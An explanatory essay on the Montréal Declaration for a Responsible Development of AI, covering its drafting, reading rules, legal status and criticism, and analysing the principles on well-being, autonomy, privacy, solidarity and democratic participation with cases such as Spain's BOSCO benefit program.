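# The ten principles of the Montreal Declaration for Responsible Development of AI

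## What the Declaration is and how its principles are meant to be read

The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence is a statement of ten ethical principles for people who build, sell, regulate or use artificial intelligence (AI). The Université de Montréal and the Fonds de recherche du Québec, a public research funding agency, released it on 4 December 2018, according to *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) from Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. The Declaration has no legal force. Each principle has between four and ten numbered sub-principles, 62 in all, which contain most of the detail. The number 5.2 means the second sub-principle under principle 5.

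The English text of Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists eighteen authors in its credits. Most are professors of philosophy, computer science, law, public health, design or library science at Quebec universities. The best known is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal, led the development committee.

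The Montreal Declaration has three aims: to build an ethical framework for developing and deploying AI, to guide the "digital transition" so that everyone benefits from it, and to open a national and international forum on making AI development equitable, inclusive and ecologically sustainable. It addresses any person, organisation or company that wants to take part in responsible development, including people who want to contest a bad project or alert the public to one. It also addresses politicians, and states that citizens expect them to provide a framework for the digital transition without delay.

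Two abbreviations recur. An AIS, or artificial intelligence system, is any computing system that uses AI algorithms, whether software, a connected object or a robot. A DAAS, or data acquisition and archiving system, is any computing system that can collect and record data, which may later train an AIS or feed its decisions. Both definitions are wide. A spam filter is an AIS just as a surgical robot is, and a networked security camera that stores its footage is a DAAS even if no AI ever analyses the pictures. (The French abbreviation for a DAAS is SAAD, which survives by mistake in 8.5 of the English text.)

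### From seven values to ten principles

The first version dates from a forum on responsible AI in Montréal in November 2017. CIRANO, a Quebec research centre and project partner, dates the announcement to 3 November. Experts in ethics, law, public policy and AI had proposed seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. The university then opened this draft to what it calls co-construction, in which citizens, experts and interested organisations deliberate on a first text before a drafting team revises it.

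The organisers held 15 workshops over three months, with more than 500 participants, according to Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*. Groups of five to eight people, each with a facilitator, discussed scenarios set in 2025 about education, health, smart cities, justice and work, then proposed ways to address their concerns. One group considered AlterEgo, an imaginary AI that assists a primary school teacher and detects learning disabilities. The participants asked who would see the data and whether the resulting profile would stay with a child for the rest of their schooling. They proposed digital literacy training for professionals, pupils and parents. In the openparliament.ca transcript of his testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, Dilhac gives a larger count of over 20 public events in eight months, some of them in Paris and Brussels,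 plus an online consultation.

The final text is based on ten values. Well-being, autonomy, democracy, responsibility and privacy (now paired with intimacy) carried over from the draft. Solidarity, equity, inclusion, caution and environmental sustainability are new, while justice and knowledge are no longer listed. Université de Montréal explains the change only by saying that the process "enriched" the Declaration, so it is unclear how much of the new list came from citizens and how much from the experts.

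| No. | Principle | Sub-principles | Same value in the 2017 draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well-being | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Respect for autonomy | 6 | Yes |
| 3 | Protection of privacy and intimacy | 8 | Yes, as privacy |
| 4 | Solidarity | 6 | No |
| 5 | Democratic participation | 10 | Yes, as democracy |
| 6 | Equity | 7 | No, though the draft had justice |
| 7 | Diversity inclusion | 6 | No |
| 8 | Prudence | 5 | No |
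| 9 | Responsibility | 5 | Yes |
| 10 | Sustainable development | 4 | No |

Knowledge is the only early value with no obvious counterpart among the headings, although 2.4, 5.10 and 6.6 all concern access to knowledge. Speaking to the committee, Dilhac rounded the total to 60 and singled out solidarity as a principle that other such documents lack. In English, Principle 8 is called "caution" in the table of contents and "prudence" on its own page.

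### Reading the principles together

The Montreal Declaration states that its principles "remain general and abstract", and Université de Montréal's English text opens with instructions for reading them. The principles are not ranked, so the tenth matters as much as the first, but a reader may give one more weight than another, or treat it as more relevant, depending on the circumstances. Readers may interpret the principles in different ways, provided the interpretation is coherent. As a general rule, the area where one principle applies sets the limit of another.

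The preamble says that interpreters should consider how to protect fundamental human capacities and goals, and should take account of the social, cultural, political and legal context. The Declaration also acknowledges that its principles reflect the moral and political culture of the society that produced them, and offers them as a basis for dialogue with other cultures.

The rule about limits is easy to apply when one principle clearly stops where another starts. Under 5.10, AI research should remain open to all, but once an algorithm probably endangers public safety, the prudence principle applies, and 8.2 advises restricting access. The rule helps much less when two principles cover the same act from the start, because each then limits the other and the rule doesn't indicate by how much.

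Dilhac gave the committee an example, reproduced on openparliament.ca. He said privacy is generally a matter of human dignity but may count for less in medicine if two conditions are met. Using the data must help improve patients' health, which involves the well-being principle, and each person must consent to the collection and use of the data, which involves the autonomy principle. He concluded that privacy rules would differ between sectors, for example between banks and hospitals.

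The example is clear, but it is an easy case because privacy and health barely conflict in it. Under 3.6, privacy consists largely of a person's control over their own data, and a patient who freely consents is exercising that control.

Dilhac's example is harder to apply when patients have not consented. Suppose a hospital wants to train a diagnostic AIS on twenty years of records without consent, because many of the patients have died or moved. The benefit to future patients could be large. Dilhac said what follows if there is both consent and benefit, but not what follows if there is only one. If he meant that both are required, the hospital cannot use the records, however large the benefit. That position is defensible, but it comes from his example and not from the reading rules, which do not rank the principles. If he meant that consent and benefit together are one sufficient justification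 among several, the hospital can argue that the circumstances justify giving well-being more weight, and the rules contain no measure by which a patient's family could prove it wrong.

Université de Montréal describes a harder case from one of the workshops. Soline, an elderly woman, can stay in her own home because a robot called Vigilo monitors the progress of her dementia, prepares her pills and talks with her. Her family can check every interaction at any time. The participants asked whether she really wants her family to know everything about her. Her dementia also makes it doubtful that she can give informed consent. Well-being is a reason to use the robot, and privacy is a reason to limit the family's access. Solidarity is a reason to consider her ties with her family, and autonomy is a reason to consider what she would have chosen. Someone who follows the reading rules could coherently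 decide to keep the family's access as it is or to restrict it to emergencies.

The rules exclude some bad arguments. Nobody may settle Soline's case by pointing out that well-being comes first on the list, or by leaving privacy out of the discussion. The rules require a decision-maker to account for every principle that applies, which has some value in a hospital committee or a ministry, but they do not determine the outcome. The Declaration occasionally addresses this with an explicit exception, in 1.4, 5.5 and 9.2. These exceptions give a reader far more guidance than the general rules do, though only in the cases that the drafters foresaw.

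### "Must", "should" and the different versions

Most sub-principles use "must" or "should", but the glossary defines neither. In ordinary usage, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation that a good reason can override. The text mostly fits this pattern, sometimes using both words in one sentence. Under 2.5, for example, AIS "must" not be built to spread lies and "should" be designed so that lies spread less. Because the whole document is voluntary, "must" signals moral seriousness but creates no legal duty.

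Many sub-principles begin "AIS must", as if the system itself had the obligation, but under 9.1 only human beings can be held responsible for decisions that follow from an AIS's recommendations. The reader therefore has to work out whether the developer, the company that bought the system, or the government that allowed it should act. Only a few provisions, such as 2.3 on public institutions, name the responsible party.

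Verbs also differ between the English text and the French one, Université de Montréal's *La Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (2018). The largest difference is in 9.2, on decisions that affect a person's life, quality of life or reputation. In English, a human being "must" take the final decision, but only "where time and circumstance permit". The French uses the weaker "devrait" (should) but makes no exception for time or circumstance. A company whose system decides in milliseconds would therefore find an excuse in the English wording that the French does not offer.

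Under the English version of 5.9, a user "should" be able to tell a chatbot from a person, where the French has "doit" (must), but the English is stricter in 7.1, on the homogenisation of society. In 4.6, the English refers to sharing risks more equitably and the French to pooling them more efficiently, which are different goals. The English glossary defines AI as techniques that let a machine simulate human "learning", while the French definition refers to human intelligence. Neither text contains a clause on which version prevails, so an argument that depends on one verb needs checking against both.

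The web page is less reliable than either. Université de Montréal's *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, the page where visitors can sign, prints sub-principle 2.2 twice and omits 2.3, which forbids public institutions to use AI systems to promote or discredit a particular conception of the good life. Its preamble also repeats one paragraph and omits another, which compares the principles to points on a moral compass and ties them to internationally recognised human rights. These look like copying errors, but anyone who reads only that page before signing will miss the one rule on autonomy addressed directly to governments.

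### Legal status and criticism

Dilhac told the committee that the Declaration is not binding. He said its purpose is to guide standards, legislation and regulation, and his group was already working to turn the principles into industrial standards. In The Conversation in December 2018, Bengio also described the principles as a basis for new rules and laws, and argued that governments would have to force businesses to use methods that reduce discrimination.

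Organisations can sign the Declaration, and 306 have done so, according to Université de Montréal's *Les organismes et entreprises signataires de la Déclaration*. Université de Montréal (2024) later examined what such a declaration does for companies and institutions. Researchers continue to cite it, usually in passing. For example, *Co-Producing AI* (2025) lists it as one example of "high-level guidance".

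*Responsible AI*, a 2024 McGill Law Journal article by McGill law professor Jennifer Raso, gives the fullest legal criticism of the Declaration. Raso notes that critics often call initiatives like the Declaration vague and easy to co-opt. Engineers and lawyers also work under broad ethical principles, but licensing regimes, complaints procedures and penalties enforce them. The Declaration has no such enforcement, and its text has no provision for monitoring signatories or hearing complaints against them. Raso does grant it some influence, since the office of Québec's chief scientist has promoted and relied on it.

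In the openparliament.ca transcript, Dilhac compared the Declaration with the Helsinki Declaration, the World Medical Association's ethical principles for medical research on human subjects, which is not binding either but is not considered worthless. The comparison partially answers the objection that the Montréal Declaration is not binding, because it shows that a voluntary text can matter. However, medical researchers normally need an ethics committee's approval before they begin, and the Montréal drafters created no counterpart to that requirement.

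Raso's second complaint concerns the drafting. She finds that the public record does not show exactly who took part, what information the leaders of the consultation received, what kind of dialogue took place or how far participants could dissent. The drafting team also lacked specialists from fields that have long criticised technology, including disability studies, race studies and media studies. The university publishes the names of the scientific team, the consulted experts and many of the workshop staff, but these lists do not identify the 500 participants. Bengio wrote that the Declaration rested on "vast consensus", a claim that is hard to assess without a record of who disagreed.

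Raso also objects that the consultations seem to have focused on imagined future problems at the expense of harms that algorithms were already causing in areas such as border security. The consultations' use of scenarios set in 2025 supports her criticism of the method. Her objection applies less to the final text, since 6.1 covers AIS that "reproduce" existing discrimination and 6.4 covers working conditions in mining and data processing.

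The sociological critique in *How to translate artificial intelligence* (Roberge, Senneville and Morin, 2020) goes further, treating the Declaration as a prime example of how stakeholders set the terms of a debate "while avoiding substantive commitment". The claim about setting the terms has some support, because experts chose the seven values before the workshops began and a team of academics wrote the final text. The list did change afterwards, however, so the experts' frame was not fixed. The claim about avoiding commitment is too sweeping as a description of the wording, since honouring 5.3 would commit a company to the real expense of opening its code to public authorities for inspection. But a company can sign, keep its code closed and face no sanction under the Declaration, so the claim is fair as a description of the consequences.

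Dilhac gave three reasons for consulting citizens, according to openparliament.ca. AI affects everyone, so everyone should have a say in its deployment. The dilemmas it raises involve many values, and in a diverse society experts may clarify them but cannot decide them alone. And the public will trust AI only if it has taken part in the conversation, although Dilhac called participation necessary for trust, not sufficient. These are good reasons to consult, and Raso's questions about dissent concern only whether this particular consultation lived up to them. The questions matter most for the second reason, because a process meant to let citizens share in hard choices should show where they disagreed with the experts and who gave way.

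Dilhac added that industry must "stop wanting to write the ethical principles" in place of citizens and experts. His own project did not fully separate industry from experts, since its credits list Joëlle Pineau as both a professor at McGill and director of Facebook's AI laboratory in Montréal.

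## Well-being, autonomy, privacy and solidarity

### Well-being

Principle 1 requires that the development and use of AIS "permit the growth of the well-being of all sentient beings". Most of its five sub-principles concern people. AIS must help individuals improve their living conditions, health and working conditions (1.1), and must let them pursue their preferences (1.2) and exercise their mental and physical capacities (1.3). AIS must not become a source of "ill-being", with one exception (1.4). Using them should not add to stress, anxiety or a feeling of being harassed by one's digital environment (1.5).

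Read literally, 1.1 is too demanding. A chess program doesn't improve anyone's working conditions, but nobody would call it irresponsible for that. Université de Montréal's French text is more plausible because it requires only that AIS *allow* individuals to improve these conditions. A chess program meets that requirement because it doesn't prevent anyone from improving them.

The glossary does not define "sentient". *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Coghlan, Parker and Lederman, 2026) uses the word for beings that can have good or bad experiences such as pain, pleasure and emotion, and notes that scientists think these include mammals, birds and reptiles. The Declaration refers to "people" or "individuals" nearly everywhere else, so the wider term in the headline looks deliberate. The term was already in the 2017 draft, in the phrase "all sentient creatures", according to *Artificial Intelligence*,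 a review of 84 sets of AI guidelines by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019).

Animals are also relevant to 1.2, which requires AIS to serve people's preferences only "so long as they do not cause harm to other sentient beings". Where there is such harm, 1.2 removes the duty to serve the preference but does not forbid serving it. Coghlan and colleagues point out that software for recognising wild animals can help conservationists protect them and poachers find them. Under 1.2, the developer has no duty to serve the poacher, but whether the developer may sell to the poacher depends on the headline and on 1.4.

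Sub-principle 1.4 allows ill-being only if it leads to a greater well-being that could not be reached any other way. A rehabilitation robot may therefore put a stroke patient through painful exercises if the patient recovers better and no gentler treatment works as well. In that case the patient gets both the pain and the benefit, but the sub-principle doesn't say that the same person must get both. The English text permits ill-being that "allows us" to achieve more well-being, where "us" could be anyone, and the French names no beneficiary at all. If a scheduling AIS made two hundred warehouse workers anxious but delivered parcels to a million customers a day earlier, the company could claim the exception by arguing that the customers' small gains add up to more than the workers' anxiety.

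The McGill law professor who criticised the drafting process also objected to this wording in 2024, arguing that the Declaration does not establish who counts as sentient or who decides when one group's well-being outweighs another's suffering. On this view, a responsible AIS could divide populations by sentience, leave hierarchies of race, gender and immigration status in place, and harm some people for the sake of an unidentified group, perhaps even AI tools.

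Much of this does not hold when 1.4 is read with the rest of the text. Sub-principle 6.1 forbids AIS from creating, reinforcing or reproducing discrimination. Its open-ended list of grounds includes sexual and ethnic differences and can also cover immigration status. The preamble describes intelligent machines as able to "interact with sentient beings, keep them company and take care of them", which implies that the machines are not sentient, though it leaves open what would follow if one became so. Because practically every human being is sentient, sorting people by sentience would exclude almost nobody.

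It is much harder to say who makes the trade-off. The warehouse company must also respect 1.1, on working conditions, and 6.3, on benefits for all, so it cannot rely on 1.4 alone. But the reading rules do not rank these provisions, and 5.6, the one sub-principle that lets citizens deliberate on a system's objectives, covers only public systems, so the company would make the trade-off itself.

Animals have less protection than the workers, because the principles on autonomy, privacy and equity cover only people, and 10.3 protects ecosystems and biodiversity rather than individual animals. Coghlan and colleagues describe farm systems that monitor animals around the clock for coughing and lameness, which could spare them suffering if somebody acts on the alerts. The same automation could support stricter confinement in multi-storey indoor farms. A company building such a farm might defend it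 under 1.4 by pointing to cheaper meat. A critic could reply that the second condition is not met, since plant-based substitutes (which AI may also help develop) could give consumers much of the same benefit. This is a serious argument, but the Declaration does not make anyone responsible for raising it.

Several recent proposals would fill this gap. Coghlan and colleagues suggest that guideline writers consult animal advocacy organisations and welfare experts, some of whom already sit on committees that set official welfare standards. *Seen but overlooked* (Giersberg, 2026) argues that animals need human representatives because they cannot argue their own case, and that even their visible reactions to a technology need interpretation. It suggests representatives such as veterinarians, behavioural biologists and animal ethicists, ideally working together.

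The Declaration still goes further than most guidelines. Coghlan and colleagues treat it as an exception because it puts sentient beings in a core principle, whereas UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics mentions animal welfare in its preamble and the European Union's AI Act does not mention animals. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) also cites the principle's headline as a good example, but offers a stronger alternative to its verb "permit", under which the main objective of AI systems would be to enhance the flourishing of all sentient life and the natural environment. Coghlan and colleagues accept, however, that guideline writers may choose a moderate position on animals because more people will support it.

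The headline does not seem to have changed the wider debate much. Martin Gibert, one of the Declaration's eighteen listed authors, later co-organised a conference on animal ethics and AI ethics. Its call for papers, Sorbonne Université's *Éthique animale et éthique de l'IA* (2023), said that people too often forget AI's consequences for animals.

### Autonomy

Principle 2 requires respect for people's autonomy and sets the goal of increasing their control over their lives and surroundings. Under 2.1, AI systems must allow individuals to fulfil their own moral objectives and conception of a life worth living. Sub-principles 2.2 and 2.3 protect that freedom.

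Sub-principle 2.2 forbids anyone to develop or use AIS to impose a particular lifestyle, either directly or through "oppressive surveillance and evaluation or incentive mechanisms". Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 major guidelines and found that only the Montréal Declaration explicitly prohibits imposing lifestyles. It is hard to decide when an incentive amounts to imposition. A health insurer that offers a small discount to customers who walk 10,000 steps a day probably stays within 2.2. If it doubles the premium for everyone else, many customers will have little real choice. The French adjective, "contraignants" (constraining or coercive), fits this second case better than "oppressive", because a price can constrain people in a way that most of them would not call oppressive.

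Public institutions have a stricter duty under 2.3. They may not use AIS to favour or discredit any one conception of the good life, even gently. The French wording is broader here too, because "défavoriser" means to put at a disadvantage. A benefits algorithm that scores applicants lower for having no fixed address would disadvantage a travelling way of life without discrediting it, so it would break the French rule more clearly than the English one.

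This strictness can look like a problem for public health. A nudge steers people by changing how choices are presented, without removing any option. Default settings are the standard example. Dilhac told the parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca, that AI "changes the architecture of choice by determining our default options". A public health service might use an AIS to remind people about vaccinations, suggest low-salt meals and discourage drinking. Sub-principle 1.1 supports all of this because it improves health, but does 2.3 forbid it?

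The answer depends on whether health is part of a particular conception of the good life or a means to almost any good life. A vaccination reminder is easy to defend, since people have reason to avoid measles however they want to live. An app that awards citizens points for abstinence and publishes a ranking is promoting one way of living. The advice about drinking falls between these cases, and 1.1 and 2.3 can conflict over it. Telling people the risks of alcohol leaves them free to decide that wine with friends is worth it, but a system designed to keep adjusting its messages until they stop drinking presupposes that this decision is wrong.

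Sub-principle 3.4 further narrows the conflict by forbidding AIS to build profiles of individuals' preferences to influence their behaviour without their free and informed consent. A health service may therefore make low-salt meals the default on every hospital menu, but it needs a patient's consent before working out which message would persuade that patient.

The other three sub-principles concern what people know and how they relate to technology. Sub-principle 2.4 calls for access to relevant knowledge, digital and media literacy, and critical thinking. The glossary's definition of digital literacy includes evaluating and creating information as well as finding it, so teaching people to operate a chatbot would not be enough. The aim is sensible, but the sub-principle does not name who should pay for the teaching, so it is hard to say who has failed if it does not happen.

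Sub-principle 2.5 bans developing AI systems to spread lies, propaganda or untrustworthy information. The ban does not cover a general-purpose chatbot that sometimes invents facts, because its developers did not build it for that purpose. Only the weaker "should" clause in 2.5, on containing such material, applies to the chatbot.

Finally, 2.6 requires developers to avoid creating dependencies through techniques that capture attention or through imitation of human characteristics that could make people confuse an AIS with a human being. The English version gives "appearance, voice, etc." as examples, while the French mentions only human appearance, so a telephone assistant with a convincing voice is clearly covered in English but arguably not in French. In both versions, 2.6 concerns dependence, whereas 5.9, on chatbots, concerns disclosure. A product can satisfy 5.9 by telling users that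 it is a machine and still violate 2.6 by using tricks that keep them from leaving.

### Privacy and intimacy

Principle 3 protects privacy and intimacy from intrusion by AIS and DAAS. Its first two sub-principles each set out an area these systems should not enter. In 3.1, the area is personal spaces where people are free of surveillance and digital evaluation. This wording is slightly circular, because it describes the protected spaces as ones without surveillance and does not list them. A bedroom is an obvious candidate, but it is unclear whether a shared office or a parked car qualifies.

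Sub-principle 3.2 protects thoughts and emotions, which a system may infer from a face, a voice or a search history. It covers uses of AI "capable of causing harm", especially those that impose moral judgments on people or their lifestyle choices. An employer who rejects applicants because software detects "insincerity" in their faces would violate it, even if nobody was filmed in a private space. A therapist who uses similar software with a patient's agreement might not violate it, as long as the use carries no real risk of harm.

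Under 3.3, people must always have a right to disconnect in their private lives, and AI systems should offer that option at regular intervals without encouraging people to stay connected. The French text refers to a choice, not a right. The difference matters for somebody who can only renew a health card online. This person is free to disconnect, but a right to disconnect would be of little use if exercising it meant losing the card. The second half of 3.3 is easier to apply. For example, a video service that automatically starts the next episode is encouraging people to stay connected.

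The rule on preference profiles in 3.4 applies well beyond health services. Targeted advertising and recommendation feeds usually work by predicting what each person will respond to. Sub-principle 3.4 permits them with free and informed consent, but accepting a long notice without reading it would probably not count as informed consent. Even valid consent does not resolve the separate concern about filter bubbles in 7.4.

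Under 3.5, a DAAS must "guarantee" the confidentiality of data and the anonymity of personal profiles. Confidentiality means preventing unauthorised access, which 8.4 also covers under data security. Anonymity is harder to guarantee, because deleting the names from hospital records still leaves dates of birth, postcodes and diagnoses. A neighbour may need only two of these to recognise someone with a rare disease. The glossary's definition of personal data includes data like these, which identify a person indirectly.

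Differential privacy is a better technique, and Jobin and colleagues found that some guidelines recommend it. It adds random noise to the results drawn from a data set. One person's presence in the data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a parameter. If ε is zero, the results do not depend on the data and are useless. With any larger value, some information about individuals can leak. Engineers can make this risk very small, but a guarantee would require removing it entirely, which they cannot do while keeping the data useful. The French text calls for "anonymisation", which is a process rather than an outcome, so engineers are more likely to be able to comply with it.

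Anonymity is also hard to reconcile with 3.6, under which people must have extensive control over the collection, use and dissemination of their personal data. If a hospital cannot tell which record belongs to a patient, it cannot delete that record when she asks. The best solution is probably to apply 3.6 while data can still be linked to a person and to require anonymity before anyone shares the data more widely. Jobin and colleagues identify another tension in AI guidelines generally, between developers' need for larger and more diverse data sets to reduce bias and individuals' desire for more control over their data.

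Sub-principle 3.6 also forbids companies from requiring users to give up "control or ownership" of their data in order to use a service. The French version mentions only ownership. A social network whose terms let users keep legal ownership of their photos, but let the company reuse them as it likes, would comply with the French rule and break the English one. The English rule is better, because formal ownership protects users little if the company can do everything an owner could.

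People should also be free to donate their personal data to research organisations (3.7). Donation is the simplest answer to the medical data problem in Dilhac's example, because the donor chooses to take part. But a person who donates her genome also reveals something about her brother's, and 3.7 does not mention his consent.

The last sub-principle, 3.8, protects personal identity. Nobody may use AIS to imitate or alter a person's appearance, voice or other characteristics in order to damage that person's reputation or manipulate others. This rule prohibits a fraudster from cloning a grandson's voice to ask his grandmother for money, but not a patient who is losing the ability to speak from cloning her own. Because the rule depends on purpose, it leaves room for satire, although a satirist may well intend some damage to a politician's reputation.

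### Solidarity

Principle 4 requires AI development to be compatible with maintaining bonds of solidarity among people and generations. Its six sub-principles cover relationships, work, care, robots and risk, but none addresses relations between generations.

Under sub-principle 4.1, AIS must not threaten fulfilling moral and emotional relationships between humans, and developers should try to foster such relationships and reduce vulnerability and isolation. AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner, test both requirements. The Declaration does not oppose such companionship, since its preamble lists keeping sentient beings company among the things that intelligent machines can do. But *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) warns that AI systems may disrupt the human relationships on which solidarity depends.

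For a companion app, 2.6 and 4.1 call for different checks. A reviewer can assess 2.6 largely by examining whether the product sends messages claiming to miss the user, pleads when the user tries to leave, or has a voice that could pass for a person's. Testing 4.1 requires following users over time to learn whether they see their friends more or less. A survey showing that users are lonelier than other people would not show that the app isolates them, because lonely people may be more likely to download it. An app could also pass one check and fail the other. A plainly artificial companion with no attention-capturing tricks might still gradually replace a teenager's friendships, although one that helped a shy user practise conversation could strengthen them.

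AIS must have the goal of collaborating with humans on complex tasks and should foster collaboration between humans (4.2). Read strictly, this rules out an agent meant to complete a whole software project alone. A looser reading would allow the agent if people still set its goals and review its work. The text better supports the strict reading, but few developers of autonomous systems could comply with it.

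Two sub-principles concern care work. AIS should not replace people in duties that require good human relationships, but should make those relationships easier (4.3), and health care systems that use AIS must consider the importance of patients' relationships with family and staff (4.4). In the workshop scenario, a robot called Vigilo cares for Soline. Having Vigilo prepare her pills so that a nurse has time to sit and talk would follow 4.3, while cancelling the nurse's visits because Vigilo can talk would go against it. Sub-principle 4.4 would not necessarily prevent the cancellation, since an administrator could consider Soline's relationship with the nurse and still decide to save the money.

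Under sub-principle 4.5, AIS development should not encourage cruelty toward robots that resemble human beings or non-human animals in appearance or behaviour. The more likely concern is the effect on people, since robots cannot suffer if machines are not sentient. Coghlan and colleagues similarly argue that smashing a computer may wrong its owner but cannot wrong the computer. Kant argued that cruelty to animals makes a person harder toward other humans. In the same way, a child who learns to enjoy kicking a whimpering robot dog may care less when a real dog whimpers. The Declaration offers no evidence for such an effect, so the modest "should" is appropriate.

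Principle 4.6 recommends that AIS improve risk management and help society share risks more equitably or, in the French version, pool them more efficiently. In insurance, these two aims can differ. An AIS that cuts an insurer's paperwork and lowers every premium by 5 per cent makes the pool more efficient but not more equitable. Charging poorer customers less would make it more equitable, but perhaps less efficient. An AIS that predicts each customer's illnesses and charges accordingly fits poorly with both versions, because the healthy then stop sharing the risks of the sick.

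Published comparisons do not support Dilhac's claim that other documents lack solidarity. Jobin and colleagues found solidarity in 6 of their 84 guidelines, the fewest for any of the eleven values they identified. They used the 2017 version of the Montréal text, so the final Declaration is not one of the six. In 2017, UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, and the South Korean government both called for a strong social safety net. In 2018, a European Commission advisory group on ethics warned that data practices focused on individuals could undermine solidarity. Hagendorff found solidarity in 10 of 21 guidelines, but his category also includes inclusion and social cohesion, so he could have counted documents that don't mention solidarity.

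Solidarity is rare in AI guidelines, as Dilhac said, and the Montréal version also differs in content. The guidelines that Jobin and colleagues reviewed mostly connect solidarity with jobs, safety nets and sharing the benefits of AI. The Montréal principle mainly concerns how people treat and care for one another. The declaration addresses the sharing of economic benefits under equity, in point 6.3.

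Luengo-Oroz (2019), in *Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of Artificial Intelligence*, cites Montréal's wording as an example of a vague definition of solidarity. He defines solidarity as sharing both the prosperity and the burdens that AI creates. For example, doctors who help train a diagnostic model might receive a royalty each time somebody uses it. The principle's headline statement is vague, since a company could satisfy it by doing almost nothing, but 4.3 gives a hospital a fairly definite reason not to replace a nurse with a robot. A royalty would not give the hospital that reason, because it could pay the nurse for her data and still dismiss her.

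## Democratic participation, equity and the inclusion of diversity

### Democratic participation

People must know what an AI system does before they can apply the rules on well-being, autonomy or privacy to it. Principle 5 therefore requires AI systems to be intelligible, justifiable and accessible, and to be subject to "democratic scrutiny, debate, and control".

Sub-principles 5.1 and 5.2 set different tests for decisions that affect a person's life, quality of life or reputation. Under 5.1, the system must be intelligible to its creators. According to the glossary, a system is intelligible when a person with the necessary knowledge can understand its mathematical model and the processes that determine it. Under 5.2, the decision should be justifiable in language that users and affected people understand. The justification requires non-trivial reasons and should give the most important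 factors in the form we would expect from a human making the same kind of decision.

A system that its creators understand may still fail to give an acceptable reason for its decisions. Suppose a lender's software adds up forty weighted numbers and rejects everyone who scores below 430. Its creators can follow every step, but "you scored 412" is not a reason anyone would accept from a bank manager. A large language model has the opposite problem. It can write a fluent paragraph of reasons for almost any decision, but even its creators cannot fully trace how the billions of numbers inside it produced that decision.

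What 5.1 requires depends on what counts as understanding. The engineers behind a language model know its architecture and how they trained it, and if that is enough, nearly every system meets the requirement. If they must also know why the model refused one applicant and accepted another, no current large language model meets it, and 5.1 rules out using such models for decisions on loans and benefits. The glossary favours the weaker reading, since it mentions the model and the processes behind it but not individual decisions. On that reading, however, 5.1 excludes almost no systems.

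The Declaration also protects creators' understanding of AI decisions more strongly than that of the people affected, since 5.1 uses "must" and 5.2 uses "should". Université de Montréal's French text narrows the gap slightly by requiring ("doit") that the justification resemble one from a human.

### A refused benefit

BOSCO is a Spanish government program that decides whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. The electricity company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a yes, a no, or a notice that it could not complete the check. According to *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) from the Tribunal Supremo, Spain's highest court, BOSCO gives no reasons for a "no", and applicants have no other way to learn them. In an example from AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*, BOSCO would automatically reject a widowed pensioner whose income is too high for the means test,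 even though she might qualify because of her status.

BOSCO applies fixed rules and may not count as an AIS. But suppose the agency replaces it with an AIS trained on past decisions, and the new system also refuses the pensioner.

As well as placing a duty on creators, 5.1 gives them grounds to demand the documentation for a component, or reject the component, if the supplier will not explain it. Without that explanation, they cannot make the whole system intelligible.

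The claimant should be able to learn that an AIS made the decision (5.8), which is not obvious when she has dealt only with her electricity company. If she complains through a chat window, she should be able to tell whether a person is answering (5.9). She should also receive reasons (5.2). The agency could try to escape 5.2 and 5.8 by having an official approve each refusal after a two-second glance, since both cover only decisions made by an AIS. (Whether that glance amounts to a human decision is a question for 9.2.)

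A 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, about a credit profile by the company Dun & Bradstreet, suggests what adequate reasons would look like. The court held that the person affected must learn the procedure and principles actually applied. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is sufficient. The explanation has to address the individual case, including how different data might have changed the result. Such an explanation might tell the pensioner that her income was 40 euros over the limit and that the system had no record of her being a widow, so she could see the mistake. But no sub-principle gives her a right to appeal or to compensation, so she could receive a clear, honest explanation of the error and still not get the discount.

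The regulator and "stakeholders" may inspect the code, whoever owns it (5.3). The glossary does not define "stakeholders". The term would probably include a pensioners' charity, and a rival software company might argue that it qualifies too. Anyone who discovers errors, unexpected effects, security breaches or data leaks must report them to the authorities, stakeholders and those affected (5.4). Reporting matters more for software errors than for those of a careless official because, as the Tribunal Supremo observed, automation multiplies errors. However, the duty covers only faults that have been discovered, so an agency that never looks for them has nothing to report. Sub-principle 5.7 helps by requiring that people can verify at all times that systems do what they were programmed for and what they are used for. These purposes can differ, for example when engineers design a system to pick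 out files for a second look and a busy office uses it to refuse claims.

The Montreal Declaration requires public access to the code of decision-making algorithms that public authorities use, unless misuse would carry a high risk of serious danger (5.5). The BOSCO litigation in Spain tested a similar rule. Civio, a transparency group, asked for the program's code in 2018. It received the technical specification and test results, but the government withheld the code on grounds of intellectual property and security. Officials warned that attackers might reach records of disability or domestic violence. Spain's Supreme Court ordered the code's release in September 2025. It held that a description of the program's functions was not enough, because only the code would allow a detailed check of whether the program followed the law. It also rejected the general argument that publishing code makes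 any program's weaknesses more serious.

That argument should also fail under 5.5, since an exception that applies to every program would nullify the rule. Sub-principle 5.5 goes further than the court on intellectual property. Civio (2025) reports that the judges gave this objection less weight because the state owned the program. Sub-principle 5.5 covers any code that an authority uses, so it would also apply to software rented from a private supplier.

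Civio won a right to BOSCO's code but was still waiting for it at the end of 2025, seven years after asking. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Civio was preparing new requests about social security and employment-service algorithms. Faults can also be found without the code. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* recounts that the group had already exposed significant errors in BOSCO in 2019.

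Some questions about the benefit can't be answered by reading the code. For example, when the evidence about an applicant is unclear, should the system risk paying someone who doesn't qualify or refusing someone who does? Under 5.6, citizens should have the opportunity and the skills to deliberate on the "social parameters" of important public systems, their objectives and the limits of their use. Deliberation is weaker than the "control" in the principle's headline, because an agency could hold a meeting, listen to citizens and change nothing.

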